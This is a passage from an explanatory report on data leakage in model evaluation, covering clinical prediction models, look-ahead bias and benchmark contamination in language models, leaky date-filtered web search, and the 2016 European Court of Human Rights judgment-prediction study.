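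Correct timestamps would not have exposed the leak in the hypertension study, because the clinics entered the diagnoses late and the prescriptions did come before them. Sepsis prediction has the same problem. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. A predictor recorded hours before the official outcome can therefore still reflect a doctor's recognition of the illness. Dates also don't help when the leak comes from filling in missing values. A figure for a country's agricultural exports in a given year has the correct date even if a program used the outcome to estimate it.

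A team can also remove a suspect predictor, retrain the model and see how far the score falls, as in the ventilation example. A large fall shows only that the model relied on the predictor, since removing a good legitimate predictor would also lower the score. Removing a leaking predictor may have little effect if other predictors carry the same information. In the civil war data, removing one of the 17 leaking variables would probably have changed little while the other 16 remained. The method also works only on predictors that somebody already suspects.

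Kamran and colleagues left the model unchanged and removed the late scores instead, which does not require suspecting any particular predictor. But the result depends on which event sets the cutoff. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, stopping at the first order for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC under two definitions of sepsis and lowered it slightly under a third. Under one of the first two definitions, stopping at the first lactate order did lower it, to 0.75.

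An implausibly high score is a useful warning that the answer may have leaked into the inputs. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a paper that claimed 97% accuracy in predicting hit songs, although earlier research had found hits hard to predict. The researchers had evaluated the model on its training data or on very similar data.

To judge whether a score is plausible, we need something to compare it with. Ye and colleagues report that earlier hypertension models had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81, which makes their own 0.87 look suspicious. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* reports about 0.77 for men who did not have the condition at the start. But there is an innocent explanation for part of the gap. Ye's test group included many people under 35, who rarely develop hypertension and are easy to rank below older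 people. Among those aged 65 and over, the AUROC was 0.74, which is within the range of the earlier models.

This check misses small leaks. The Epic model's score of 0.62 was modest, but it still depended partly on doctors' orders. In the civil war data, 99% accuracy is less surprising than it sounds, because repeating last year's answer gives 97.5%.

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can detect a leak, and that researchers need to work out how each predictor affects the outcome over time. They seem right that statistics can't prove a leak, though statistics can reveal a suspiciously strong predictor. Only someone who knows the clinic or the dataset can say whether that predictor would have been available in time to make the prediction.

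Kapoor and Narayanan try to draw out this knowledge with a *model info sheet*, 21 questions that researchers answer about their own study, including why every predictor is legitimate. The preprint reports that none of the four civil war errors was visible from the papers alone. This is a problem for anyone who appraises studies by reading them, as PROBAST+AI assessors usually do. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the sheets would have exposed all four errors, but they already knew where the errors were, so this is weak evidence that the sheets would work for someone who did not. They also acknowledge that nobody can check the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may give reviewers false confidence.

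### When the doctor's suspicion is the predictor

Some predictors break no rules but still make a model useless to the person it is meant to help. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at noon because she suspects sepsis, and a model that uses the order as a predictor raises an alert ten minutes later. The alert is accurate, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. Signalling questions 2.3 and 2.4 of PROBAST+AI would both get a "yes", because the order was in the record when the model ran and the doctor placed it without knowing how the case would turn out. A prospective test would not expose the problem either, because doctors will keep ordering cultures for new patients and the model will keep using those orders.

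Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, although the leaked information would also be available in real use. Whether it is a fault depends on the capability claim. If the claim is that the model can predict for a hospital manager how many intensive-care beds the wards will need tonight, doctors' orders are excellent predictors and there is no reason to leave them out. If the claim is that the model warns doctors of sepsis they have not noticed, any score that includes the time after the order overstates what the model can do. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* makes a similar distinction, in that kidney models with incorporation bias can usefully sort patients who have the disease now even if they cannot predict it early.

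One objection is that an order is a poor sign of what doctors know. A doctor may order a lactate test as a routine precaution and think no more of it, or a night doctor may order a culture that the day doctor never hears about. An alert after the order could still help in such cases, but a test that stops at the first order gives the model no credit for it. Such a test can also give the model too much credit, because a doctor may be worried for an hour before she orders anything. A worried nurse may check a patient's temperature more often, so even a model that uses only vital signs can pick up her suspicion. Kamran and colleagues treat orders only as a stand-in for recognition and concede that old records rarely show which patients a doctor would otherwise have missed.

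The choice of cut-off is therefore partly arbitrary, and a single score will mislead some readers. Kamran and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both report the score before the first order and before the formal onset, so a hospital can choose the figure that matches its purpose. For a warning system, the score before the first order is the better guide. As the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains, once doctors have ordered tests or treatment they already suspect sepsis, so a prediction is unlikely to change what they do.

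A model that relies on doctors' suspicion also depends on doctors acting on that suspicion without waiting for an alert. If they came to trust the alerts and waited for one before ordering a culture, the order would be missing when the model ran, just as the post-hoc feature was missing from the 1,000 cases. The model would then miss some patients it used to catch, and their doctors, still waiting for an alert, would not have ordered cultures either.

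## Why is splitting the data by date not enough?

Checking every predictor by hand is slow, so many teams use a simpler safeguard called a *temporal split*. They train a model on earlier cases and test it on later ones.

Suppose a hospital has records from 2019 to 2024 and wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. The team sets a cutoff of 31 December 2021, trains the model on what the hospital knew by then, and tests it on patients who went home in 2022. It then moves the cutoff forward a year, retrains the model and tests it on 2023, and does the same for 2024. The team now has three scores, so it can see whether the model's 2022 score was unusually good.

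A random split makes for an easier test than a split by date because it puts patients from the same week into both the training and test sets. A model tested on a patient from a flu outbreak may have trained on others from that outbreak, including some who fell ill later, whose data would not be available in real use. Splitting by date removes this advantage. It also tests the model on data affected by changes since the training period, such as a new drug or admissions policy.

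The cutoff applies to outcomes as well as patients. On 31 December 2021, nobody knows whether a patient who went home on 20 December will be back by 19 January. If the team trains on her outcome, it uses information from after the cutoff. It should therefore drop the last 30 days of discharges from the training set, which leaves a gap between the two periods. The gap also makes it less likely that hospital stays from one long illness end up in both sets. Finance researchers call this gap an embargo, and *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends one along with rolling tests.

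### The dates inside each case

A temporal split separates earlier cases from later ones, but a case can still contain information recorded after the prediction would have been made, such as a discharge code. Suppose a patient arrives in March 2022 and dies of a cardiac arrest. Her row in the test set contains the code for that arrest, as do the training rows of patients who died the same way in 2021. The model learns to associate the code with death from the training rows, then uses it to predict her death. Moving the cutoff forward each year repeats the error, and the steady scores may make the model look reliable.

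Other leaks can remain after a split by date. In the Maine hypertension study, the team tested its model on a later year, but blood-pressure drugs still revealed undiagnosed cases. In an experiment on court judgments, a leak also remained after the data was split by date.

Old figures can also change after they are published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, the energy company, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original numbers, so a model tested on "1999" data may be given earnings figures that no investor saw in 1999. Economists can avoid this by using archives that keep each data series as it stood on every past date. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used such an archive in *Reading or Remembering?* to test forecasts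 of US growth and inflation.

### Outcomes a language model has already read

Even if a tester gives a language model only old inputs, the answer can leak because the model may have learned it in training. The developer, not the tester, chooses the training data. Those data contain nothing, or almost nothing, from after a date called the *training cutoff*. In a *back-test*, the tester asks the model about past events as if they had not yet happened. If the events happened before the training cutoff, the training data may include their outcomes. Economists call the resulting advantage *look-ahead bias*.

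Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a language model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although it did not exist when the calls took place. They also asked a model to pick the winners of close US House races from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70–80% of the time in races decided by 0.5% to 2%. This is strong evidence of look-ahead bias if each candidate in such races has a roughly even chance beforehand, as political scientists commonly assume.

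Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not stop it from using that knowledge. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters after 2010. For quarters after its actual training cutoff in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time, though there have been few such quarters so far.

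Hiding names and dates is also unreliable. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an investor call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. Even a model that stops giving correct answers may only be imitating a worse forecaster. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that once a model has trained on the outcomes, no one can tell from its answers alone how well it would have forecast them without that knowledge.

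A model can benefit from even a vague memory of an outcome. Researchers often score forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give 40% to an event that then happened, for a score of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth reduces the score by a fraction 1 − (1 − *w*)².

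In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026), who derived this formula, also measured how memorized outcomes affect a model's forecasting score. They trained two copies of an open model on news-style documents about forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the second copy's were the same documents with the outcomes removed. The first copy's Brier score was better than the second's by about 0.01 on questions where it had seen one document, and by 0.063 where it had seen 64.

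### Look-ahead bias in financial forecasts

Look-ahead bias matters in finance because a strategy that worked in a back-test may lose real money. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading programs, all running on GPT-4o, on six months of 2021, well before the model's training cutoff, and on the last six months of 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods, but the programs' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second. Memory probably explains some of this drop, but not necessarily all of it, because the periods may also have differed in which shares rose and how predictable they were.

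*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests more directly whether a model has memorized outcomes. The researchers first gave the model only a company's name and a date and asked whether the share price rose or fell, with "unknown" as a third option. In an example from the slides for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020. The researchers then had the model make forecasts from news, and these were more accurate in the cases where it seemed to have memorized the outcome. According to the *Discussion* slides from the same conference, a typical increase in apparent memory strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. The researchers found no significant effect after the training cutoff.

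A cleaner approach is to use models trained only on data from before the events they are asked to predict. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch on web pages, with a different cutoff for each model, from the end of 2013 to the end of 2024. They had the models label about 61,000 company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and compared the labels with the next day's returns. When the model with the previous year's cutoff labelled each year's headlines, a typical improvement in the label went with a return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model labelled all the headlines, the difference in return was 0.330 percentage points, about a sixth more.

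The premium of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) in the abstract of *DatedGPT* applies only to the part of the 2024 model's labels that differs from the earlier models' labels. It does not show that look-ahead nearly doubles the result.

A sixth is much less than the drop in *Profit Mirage*. This may be because Yan and colleagues compared models on the same headlines, so differences between periods could not affect the result. It may also be because their models are small, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and have memorized less than GPT-4o.

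Arunkumar and colleagues also used dated models as a baseline for memory. They gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US growth had been above 2%. Even models that could not have known the answer had AUROCs of up to 0.64, because their general leanings about certain dates and periods happened to match the answers. A score above 0.5 on such a question is not proof of memory. Six of seven modern models beat a family of dated models on the same questions, which is better evidence of memory.

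However, when the models read central-bank statements for an actual growth forecast, the test covered too few quarters to show whether memory helped. Memory appeared to change the forecast error by a few percent, but the test could reliably detect only changes of at least about 9% to 13%.

### How to date the training text

A dated model's cutoff is only as reliable as the dates on its training text. A web page may carry the wrong publication date, or its owner may have rewritten it since. Yan and colleagues used the date a crawler saved the page. A page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot describe anything that happened after 2015. *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of dated models for scientific text, similarly uses the latest date on which the text could have been written.

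Developers usually follow this first stage with *instruction tuning*, in which the model learns from examples how to answer questions. People or newer models write most of these examples, which can introduce newer facts. Yan and colleagues therefore had a newer model write questions and answers from each year's documents, and used a program to reject any that contained words not in the document, except connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions.

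*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checks another family of dated models for leaks by asking about US presidents. The model with a 1999 cutoff names the winner of the 1992 election but none of the five later winners. Passing this check does not rule out smaller leaks, and the paper acknowledges that wrong publication dates could have let some later text into the training data.

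Choosing text with hindsight can also leak later information. Sarkar and Vafa point out that a collection of old articles about companies that still exist today leaks the fact that those companies survived, even if every article is correctly dated.

The main drawback of dated models is that they are small. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, the largest of which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained only on English text written before 1913. Such models can help measure look-ahead bias, but a buyer can't use them to find out how well a leading commercial model forecasts.

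### When does a model's knowledge end?

Researchers usually test commercial models only on events after the stated training cutoff. Developers publish that date to tell users when answers may be out of date, and Paleka and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee the model knows nothing about later events. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's knowledge of a source often ends at a date far from the stated cutoff, and that this date varies between sources. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates when a model's knowledge ends by asking it about events over several years and finding the point where its answers get worse, which for Grok-4 was late 2024.

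An error in a model's stated cutoff date harms a test most when the model's knowledge extends past that date. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, and found an error in the other direction. Its central-bank documents stop on 2 November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. This does not contaminate a test on later documents, but it would mislead anyone who assumed that the model had read all the documents from 2023.

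Paleka and colleagues report a possible case of the opposite error. GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When their prompt gave the cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a meeting.

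Researchers disagree about whether tuning a model after its main training adds newer facts. Paleka and colleagues think that user feedback collected later can leak a little newer information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that such feedback extends a model's knowledge. The 2023 paper *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* suggests later exposure, possibly through tuning, as one explanation for an odd result with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but OpenAI has not published the details needed to check. A company can also add facts to the standing instructions it gives a model with every question. Anthropic's instructions for one version of Claude reportedly named the US president inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

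Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Testing only on events after the model's release is even safer if the developer does not update the model or its instructions.

### Search engines in back-tests

A forecaster needs recent news, so many AI forecasting systems can search the web. In a back-test, researchers try to recreate the past by limiting the search to pages from before a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these date limits on about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They searched for pages from before each question opened and had a language model check roughly 100 pages per question for information from after that date.

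| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the date limit | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave strong evidence of the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

The model used for checking gave the same rating as people on 76% of the 134 pages that both rated, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

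Later information got into the search results in several ways. One search returned a database of missile launches that went online in 2017 but whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023. Another returned an article from 2016 with a sidebar linking to news from December 2023. A third page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. For a question on whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025, and the absence of a war from it revealed the answer.

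To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues chose 93 questions from 2025, all later than their model's training cutoff, for which at least one page revealed the answer. The model's average Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, little better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. The score was 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer. Leakage would probably improve scores less in an ordinary back-test, because these were the worst-affected questions and the model saw the leaking pages without the clean ones around them.

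The search engine's ranking can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages on the city's virology institute ranked high. The pages may be old, but their ranking probably reflects what people came to care about during the pandemic.

Some teams use a second language model to remove leaking pages from the search results. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of 10,000 results still leaked after such filtering. Even this rate could affect many questions, because a system may read dozens of results for each one. If leaks were spread evenly and a system read 50 results per question, about half of all questions would have at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the actual share should be lower. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) finds a suspect result in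 14 of 76 questions (18%) after its own filtering.

A frozen copy of old pages is safer than a live search. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed archive of Reddit posts and lets the model read only those written before the forecast date.

The choice of questions can still give away the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2024 collects questions that already have an answer, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be certain until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known back-test had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Live forecasting tournaments avoid all these leaks, but the results can take months.

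### Coding problems grouped by date

Programming contests regularly publish new problems, so it is easy to test coding models on problems newer than their training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and labelled each with its contest date. GPT-4o did noticeably worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode published after the model's training cutoff in October 2023 than on earlier ones. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, around the time of the model's release. Jain and colleagues conclude that both models had probably trained on the older problems. Splitting problems by date does not detect leaks inside the task itself, such as a solution left among the files.

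One objection is that the later problems may be harder. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* offers some evidence against this for two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The models did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only if the problems dated from before the training cutoff. Difficulty lowered their scores in both periods. We would expect this pattern if the models had memorised solutions from GitHub.

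Zhang and Stadie tested the objection more directly by comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with newer models, which could have trained on problems from both before and after the two cutoffs. If problems had become harder in late 2023, the newer models should have had more trouble with them too. Relative to the newer models, GPT-4o dropped by 9 percentage points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither dropped significantly at any other date tested. Harder problems cannot easily explain why the two models dropped at different times, each at its own cutoff.

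The objection is much stronger for forecasting questions. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came after their training cutoffs, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. A model's training data is more relevant to events just after its cutoff than to events a year later. This advantage is legitimate, because a user asking soon after the cutoff would benefit from it too. The usual check, comparing scores before and after the cutoff, can therefore indicate a leak where there is none.

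Zhang and Stadie therefore look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, because useful knowledge should become outdated gradually, while memorised answers stop at that date. They also compare the model with another whose knowledge should age in the same way. In these comparisons, the apparent leaks in five models were no longer significant, though the test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10 on the Brier score. However, they found a sudden drop for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff.

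The absence of a drop does not prove that a test is uncontaminated either. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. When models instead had to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, most did worse on the later papers. Rewording the LiveCodeBench problems also removed the drop there. In both cases, the models had probably seen the older material but no longer recognised it after the rewording. If so, rewording may both make the score fairer and hide the evidence that the model trained on the originals.

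Someone deciding whether to use a model may not care much why its score drops on later cases, because those cases are closer to the ones she will have. The cause matters more when she compares two models with different cutoffs. If she tests both only on cases after the later cutoff, neither can use memorised answers, but the newer model will still have more recent knowledge of the world. That knowledge is an advantage today, though it does not show that the newer model reasons better about the future.

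## Did programs really predict court judgments?

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its published judgments describe the facts of a case first and give the ruling at the end. In 2016, researchers announced a program that used parts of a judgment to determine, with 79% accuracy, whether the court had found a violation. Newspapers reported that computers could now predict judges' decisions. Critics objected that the facts section of a judgment is not available until the judges have decided the case.

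The word "prediction" covers two tasks here. *Outcome classification* means inferring a decision from text written after it. *Outcome forecasting* means inferring a decision from material that existed before it. A program that is good at classification may be poor at forecasting, which is what a lawyer needs when a client is waiting for a ruling.

### The 2016 experiment

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) used 584 judgments in English on three articles of the Convention: 250 on Article 3 (prohibition of torture and inhuman treatment), 80 on Article 6 (right to a fair trial), and 254 on Article 8 (right to private and family life). For each article, they chose equal numbers of cases with and without a violation, so random guessing would be right half the time.

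The court's judgments have a standard layout, which let the team test the sections separately. The *Circumstances* section covers what happened to the applicant and how the national courts handled the complaint. The *Law* section contains the two sides' legal arguments and the court's reasoning. The team removed the last section, in which the court announces its ruling.

The program counted how often each judgment used certain phrases of one to four words. It also sorted the phrases into 30 "topics", groups of phrases that tend to appear in the same cases. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classification method, then gave each phrase or topic a weight for or against a violation and used the weights to classify the cases. The team scored it by tenfold cross-validation, each time training it on nine-tenths of the cases and testing it on the remaining tenth.

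| Text given to the program | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Both | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

This test was retrospective. The outcomes were already public, and because the team split the cases at random, the program could learn from a 2014 judgment before classifying one from 2004.

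Aletras and colleagues would have preferred to use applications to the court and the briefs (written arguments) that the parties submit later. They had no access to these documents, so they used the published judgments as a "(crude) proxy". They wrote that their result supports advance prediction only if the text of the judgments is similar enough to that of the applications and briefs, and that this assumption needs more evidence.

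### How the press reported it

University College London announced the result in *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), but also quoted one of the researchers, Vasileios Lampos, as saying that ideally they would have tested the program on applications. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, included the same quotation but called the method the first to "forecast" the outcomes of a major international court. UK Human Rights Blog's *Computer algorithm predicts most Strasbourg judgments* (2017) welcomed the result as "proof of concept".

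The Independent's *Robot judges could soon be helping with court cases* went much further, describing an AI judge that looked at legal evidence, considered ethical questions and agreed with Europe's most senior judges "in almost every case". The program actually counted phrases and disagreed with the judges in about one case in five.

Some of the confusion comes from jargon. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that in machine learning, to "predict" a label means to infer it, even if the answer is already public, whereas lawyers use the word for future events. "Forecast" refers only to future events, so Penn Today's version was wrong.

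The researchers also suggested that the court could use such a program to pick out applications that probably involve a violation and deal with them first. Their experiment gives little support for this. In 2015, the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. The researchers gave the program only cases that had passed the first stage of this filter, and never gave it an application.

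### Does the facts section give away the ruling?

The court writes the Circumstances section itself. Suppose a prisoner complains about an overcrowded cell. If the judges are going to find a violation, their summary will probably give the cell's size and the number of men in it. If they are going to find none, because the prisoner spent only nine days there, it will probably give more space to the dates. Both versions may be true, but a program trained on hundreds of such summaries could learn to tell them apart.

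Aletras and colleagues acknowledge that the court's wording "may be tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They give three reasons for thinking this problem is limited, one of which is that the court has little power to investigate facts and so usually relies on what national courts have already established. PeerJ's *Review History* (2016) shows that a reviewer challenged this reason before publication. The reviewer asked whether the program should read the national courts' accounts instead, if the court mostly repeats them. Those accounts exist before the Strasbourg judgment does.

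Another reason is that the court can't openly show bias, so it has to present the facts neutrally. The reviewer replied that open bias was the smaller worry. The people who write the facts section also help to reach the legal conclusion, so they have good reason to stress the facts they know will matter. *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (Pasquale and Cashwell, 2018) adds that a court under pressure to look impartial has a reason to be less open about what drove its decision.

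The last reason is that the two sides rarely dispute the facts in this section and argue only about their legal significance. But two accounts can be equally accurate and still emphasise different things. Pasquale and Cashwell are concerned with how the parties described the events before the court wrote its version.

The critics have the stronger argument, because the three reasons mostly concern whether the summaries are fair, and a fair summary can still reveal the ruling. The reviewer's objections also improved the paper. The first draft had described the program's input as information available to the judges before they made any decision, and the warnings about a crude proxy were added during three rounds of revision. But neither the reviewer nor Pasquale and Cashwell measured how much the court's wording helped the program, which nobody could do without text from before the decision.

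Pasquale and Cashwell compare the experiment to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast yesterday from a nutritional analysis of what was on the plate at the time. This describes the timing fairly. They also suggest, less convincingly, that given enough data on the judges' breakfasts or shirt buttons, a program could also find some meaningless pattern that raised its accuracy from 50% to 79%. But a pattern that arises by chance in nine-tenths of the cases will normally fail in the remaining tenth, which is why the team tested the program on cases it had not learned from. The team tried several combinations of text and reported the best, which may have raised the score slightly but can't explain a gain of 29 percentage points over 584 cases. The program had found a real pattern, though possibly one in how the court writes.

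### Was the program shown the verdict?

Some of the text in the 2016 experiment directly revealed the ruling. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues reported in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021) that the inputs still contained arguments in which the court referred to the outcome, and that this had made the results too optimistic. Removing the final section of a judgment is not enough, because the court often states in its legal reasoning that it has found a violation.

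This has created the exaggerated impression that the program was simply given the answer. It was 76% accurate using the Circumstances section alone, which contains none of the court's legal reasoning, but only 62% accurate using the Law section, which contains the revealing arguments.

That 62% is less informative than it looks, because 360 of the 584 judgments had no Law section that the team could use. A program that could read the ruling in each of the other 224 and guessed in the rest would have been right about 69% of the time. One reason the team's program did worse may be that the team deleted very common words, using a standard list that includes "no" and "not". This turns both "there has been a violation of Article 8" and "there has been no violation of Article 8" into "violation article 8".

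The revealing arguments may still have affected the headline figure through the topics, which seem to draw on more than the facts. One topic for Article 8 consists largely of phrases from the article itself, such as "prevention disorder crime", which the court normally quotes in its legal reasoning. Any effect was probably modest, since adding the topics to the Circumstances raised the average by only three points. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, a later experiment that corrected the error and covered nine articles averaged 75% accuracy.

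*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022) distinguishes three tasks. *Outcome identification* is finding a ruling that the text states, *outcome-based judgement categorisation* is inferring the ruling from the rest of the judgment, and *forecasting* is inferring it from documents that predate the judgment. In these terms, the 2016 experiment was mostly categorisation, with a little identification.

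### The same cases before and after judgment

Medvedeva and colleagues found a way to test the critics' arguments with data, using documents written before the outcome of a case was known. When the court wants a government to respond to an application, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions. It does this for roughly 15–20% of applications, often years before it gives judgment, and it has published these documents online since 2000.

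The team used application numbers to match the summaries with the court's later decisions. It then trained each program twice on the same cases, once with the facts sections of the final decisions and once with the earlier summaries and questions. The programs had to classify each case by whether the court had found a violation of at least one article. Applications that the court had rejected as unfounded counted as cases without a violation.

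Both versions used the same temporal split. For the 2019 test, for example, the team trained the programs on cases the court decided between 2000 and 2018, then tested them on 540 cases from 2019. A difference in scores therefore could not be due to easier cases or a random mixture of years.

One of the three programs was an SVM that counted phrases, much like the 2016 program. The other two used BERT, an early language model that uses each word's context. *Hierarchical BERT* processes a document's paragraphs one at a time and then combines them, while *LEGAL-BERT* had already been trained on a lot of legal text. The table gives each program's macro F1, averaged over violations and non-violations. Each pair of figures shows the score on the facts in the final decision, then the score on the earlier summary.

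| Year of test cases | SVM | Hierarchical BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.66 | 0.82 → 0.58 |
| 2017 | 0.78 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.66 | 0.84 → 0.64 |
| 2018 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.64 |
| 2019 | 0.79 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.60 |
| 2020 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.57 |

In the first four years, every program did worse on the summaries, by between 0.11 and 0.30. Splitting the cases by date did not prevent this, because the court still wrote the facts of each test case after deciding it. Two PROBAST+AI signalling questions would have revealed the problem. A facts section fails question 2.4 because it does not exist at the time of prediction, and question 2.3 because its writers know the outcome.

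The forecasts were at best modestly better than a simple rule. In 2019, 58% of the test cases ended in a violation, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right 58% of the time. The best forecast was right 67% of the time. In 2018, the figures were 60% and 68%. In 2020, the rule would have been right 67% of the time and beaten all three programs on both kinds of text. The comparison is slightly unfair to the programs, because they were trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, which gave them no basis for favouring the more common answer. The rule would also have a very low macro F1, about 0.40 in 2020, because it never identifies a case without a violation.

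Hierarchical BERT's macro F1 on the facts sections fell from 0.92 in 2019 to 0.56 in 2020, mainly because the share of violations it recognised fell from 93% to 38%. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in the documents' length, vocabulary and format, in the mix of countries and in the court's policies, but could not explain the drop.

Scores on the summaries fell by only 0.03 to 0.04 between 2019 and 2020. If the 2020 cases had been unusually hard, we would expect those scores to have fallen further, so the larger fall on the final decisions more likely came from their text or from how the team extracted it. Whatever the cause, programs that seemed excellent in one year were poor in the next, and nobody could have predicted this from an average over earlier years.

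### Leakage and missing information

The gap between the two columns of scores cannot be attributed to the court's hindsight alone, because the summaries also contain less information. They give only the applicant's side, since the government has not yet replied. The court writes the final version after it has heard both sides. A human expert would also do better with the fuller account, even if whoever wrote it did not know how the case would end.

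The pattern of errors suggests that this matters. When given the summaries, the programs were better at recognising violations than non-violations. In the 2019 test, for example, the SVM's F1 was 0.73 for violations and 0.57 for non-violations. Medvedeva and colleagues attribute the difference to the one-sided summaries, in which every applicant seems to have suffered a violation. When given the facts from the final decisions, the SVM scored about the same on both outcomes, 0.79 and 0.80.

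The team also tested whether the gap arose because facts sections were longer, averaging about 2,000 words compared with about 1,800 for the earlier documents. The researchers cut words from the middle of each facts section until it was about as long as the matching earlier document, then ran the SVM again. Its macro F1 was 0.77 for 2018, 0.83 for 2019 and 0.61 for 2020, compared with 0.78, 0.79 and 0.62 for the full text, so length does not explain the gap.

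Medvedeva and colleagues conclude from this that the final ruling affects how the court words the facts, but the test doesn't establish that. A shortened facts section still includes material from the government's side, so it may contain more useful information than a summary of the same length.

Another detail of the experiment supports their conclusion better. Hierarchical BERT read only the first eight paragraphs of each document, and at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each paragraph. The team notes that these paragraphs usually concern the applicant and the procedure, and that the events behind the complaint tend to come later. Yet the program scored 0.92 on the 2019 cases using only these openings. The government's version of the disputed events is unlikely to explain such a high score if most of it comes after the text the program read.

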